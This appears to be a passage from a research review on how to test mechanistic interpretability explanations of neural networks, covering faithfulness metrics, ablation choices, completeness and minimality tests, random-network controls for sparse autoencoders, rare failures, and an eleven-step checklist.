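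*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Ablating the connections between heads instead of whole heads raised the typical score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name by a wider margin than GPT-2 did. Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of with an average, lowered the score, and averaging over more prompts raised it.

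The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in real data. The circuit they tested was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and on a few it scored tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

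These choices can change which circuit is correct, as Miller and colleagues showed with a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". Other researchers had built it from a known program. One of its connections carries information about each token's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing the activation with one from another input preserves the information, since positions are the same in every input, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic search methods failed on this model. All three, adapted to search for connections, recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation that the search used.

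If a score depends heavily on which ablation is used, part of it comes from the test and not from the circuit. Researchers should choose the main ablation before they see any results, explain why it suits the question, and report the score under at least one other ablation.

### What a shared benchmark fixed

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which many of these choices are already made for the researcher. Each prompt comes with a fixed altered version, and everything outside the circuit takes the value it would have on that version. Some of the test data is private, and for the task with names, the private part contains names that don't appear in the public data.

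The benchmark also separates two questions that researchers had been mixing up. Both are answered using a circuit's faithfulness, $f$, which is like the fraction of loss recovered but uses the logit difference instead of the loss and takes the fully ablated model as the baseline.

Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it as a curve. One measure is the area under the curve, which is higher when the circuits do the task well. The other is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, which is lower when the circuits behave like the model. If $f$ were 1.3 at every size, the first measure would be 1.3, which would look excellent, and the second would be 0.3, which would show that the circuits behave differently from the model.

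*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes the second measure. Some components, such as two heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, push against the right answer. A search method that correctly ranks them as important will add them to small circuits, which lowers $f$ and worsens the score.

The benchmark includes random circuits and a model trained to contain a known circuit, two controls that any circuit study could copy. On GPT-2's name task, random circuits scored 0.75 on the second measure, where 0 is best, and a method that tests each connection separately scored 0.02. But when the same method ranked the connections of the model with the known circuit, a connection in the circuit outranked one outside it only 28% of the time, compared with 44% for the random control. A nearly perfect score on one model therefore didn't mean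 that the method could find the right connections in another. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they gave this slow method too few examples, or that testing connections one at a time misses how they work together.

### Missing and unnecessary parts

A circuit can reproduce the model's answers and still leave out parts that the model uses. For example, Wang and colleagues found a group of "name mover" heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. If an experimenter removes them, other heads that normally do little copy the name instead. A circuit without these backup heads can pass an ordinary faithfulness test, because the test never removes the main heads.

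They proposed a completeness test to detect such gaps. It removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that both change in the same way. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, completeness requires that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every set } K \text{ of parts of } C.$$

Suppose removing the name movers lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.0 in the full model, but from 3.1 to 0.2 in the circuit. The full model's logit difference is then 2.8 higher than the circuit's, so something outside the circuit is compensating for the missing name movers.

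Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contains nothing it doesn't need. Removing one part at a time is not enough to test this, because a necessary part may have a backup inside the circuit. The test therefore allows the experimenter to remove other parts first. For every part $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other parts for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

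With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, even if each head counts as a single part, so researchers try only some of them. The circuit did much better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. The tests also left the MLPs running. Removing any one MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made GPT-2 unable to do the task, so testing parts one at a time would again have missed something important.

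### Different explanations with the same score

An explanation that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to calculate XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates.

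One neuron can have several valid interpretations because its activation can take many values, while a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5. The choice of threshold also affects how we can interpret later neurons.

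They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for them inside the network. They found both, in 159 places in total. Each match was perfect, and even when they changed the network's internal values, its output always changed as the algorithm predicted.

Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so a language model, which has to do many things with the same parts, might be less ambiguous. XOR is also easy to match because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise. But a larger network that recognised handwritten digits still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

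Someone who only wants predictions may accept several valid explanations, as long as they all predict the same thing. But they are a problem for a developer who plans to edit a neuron because one explanation describes it as an AND gate. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one in these experiments. A better check is to look for an input or an edit for which the explanations predict different results, and try it on the model. If nobody can find one, the researcher should report all the explanations that passed.

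Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test this for two models, they make variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. They then check whether a model's internal activations are closer to its own variant's than to the other model's. The score is near 1 if the variant's are closer about half the time, which means the models probably share an interpretation, and 0 if the variant's are always closer.

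One test of the method used transformers that ran six hand-written algorithms to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Different algorithms that sorted the list had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with algorithms that counted. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method could save work if a small model solves a task in the same way as a large one. But it depends on knowing which parts are outside the circuit, and it can't choose among the thousands of interpretations of the XOR network, because it compares models without producing an interpretation of them.

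### Structure in networks that learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance, some seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should routinely run their methods on networks with random weights.

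In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on these models and on the originals, and had a language model describe what each autoencoder unit responds to. The same language model then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated the unit.

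Units from random networks scored about as well as units from trained ones in many settings, especially with the larger models. Scores were close to chance in a control where the model received fresh random noise in place of each token.

The descriptions of the random networks were correct. A random network still turns the same word into the same vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a unit that is active on "river", and "the word river" describes that unit accurately. But the network has learned nothing, so the description is only about the text. Heap and colleagues found that the number of different tokens that activate a unit is a better sign of learning. Units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, but still to only one or a few in random models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score can't prove that autoencoders find something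 in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing there.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested partly random autoencoders on an unchanged language model. In one version, each unit added a fixed, randomly chosen vector to the reconstruction. In another, what activates each unit was chosen at random and fixed. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing facts in the model. But a third version let each vector rotate by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn. The result is therefore stronger evidence that these scores are a poor way to distinguish autoencoders than that autoencoders learn nothing.

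Random networks also provide a statistical test. If an explanation of the trained model scores higher than all the explanations the same method finds for 20 random networks, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar and suggests harder comparisons, such as randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint. For replacement tests, the deletion and wrong-program controls used on attention heads serve a similar purpose.

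### Averages that hide rare failures

A rare failure barely changes the average loss, as the earlier example of an unusual trigger showed. If an explanation matches a model perfectly except on one input in 100,000, where it raises the loss by 10 nats on every token, the average rises by $10/100{,}000 = 0.0001$ nats per token, assuming all inputs are equally long. If the failure affects only one token in an input of 1,000, such as the token that decides whether the model refuses a request, the average rises by 0.0000001 nats. A tester who allows a rise of 0.15 nats would accept an explanation with 1,500 separate failures of the first kind, or 1.5 million of the second.

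A test set of ordinary size will probably contain no such input. With 10,000 random inputs, the chance of including at least one is about 10%. But a service that handles 100 million inputs a day would receive about 1,000 such inputs.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap when they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common. Rare features contribute so little to the average that an autoencoder can miss them and still score well.

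The tester has to measure rare cases separately, by collecting inputs where the feared behaviour occurs, reporting the largest errors as well as the mean, and searching for inputs that make the explanation fail. Finding no failures is less reassuring when the search was brief. In Bushnaq and colleagues' work on splitting up weights, a longer search for damaging combinations found a KL divergence nearly 50 times as large as a short one did.

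### A checklist

The steps below are in the order someone would carry them out. The early ones settle choices that researchers could otherwise adjust, even unintentionally, after seeing the results.

1. **State the claim.** Write down what the explanation is for, which parts and inputs it covers, and whether it has to match the model's internal steps. Set the limits on lost performance and size.
2. **Fix the test.** Choose the ablation, the text used for any averages, the formula and the order of averaging. Name one alternative ablation to report as well.
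3. **Divide the text.** Use one part to find explanations, another to choose between them, and a third only once, for the final score. Add a set of rare inputs that matter for the purpose.
4. **Score the trivial answers.** Include deleting the part, an n-gram table, and a description such as "always true". If one of these passes, change the test.
5. **Run the method on random networks.** Use at least 20, and a model with a known circuit if one is available.
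6. **Run the replacement test on the unused text.** Give the raw losses, the baselines and the uncertainty. For a condition or label, also give its coverage.
7. **Look for missing and unnecessary parts.** Remove the same parts from the circuit and from the model, in groups as well as singly, and compare the effects.
8. **Look for rivals.** Repeat the search with different random starting points and settings. If two explanations pass, find an input or an edit on which they disagree.
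9. **Search for the worst cases.** Report the largest errors, read the inputs that caused them, and say how long the search took.
10. **Predict something new.** Write down a mistake the model should make if the explanation is right, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket circuit, and then test it.
11. **Test the readers.** Give some of them a false explanation of the same length and style, and others none.

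An exploratory study can skip most of these steps if it presents its result as a hypothesis. Someone who claims to have explained one behaviour should complete at least the first eight. A claim that a model has no dangerous behaviour needs all eleven, and even then the ninth step can show only that nobody has found a failure yet.
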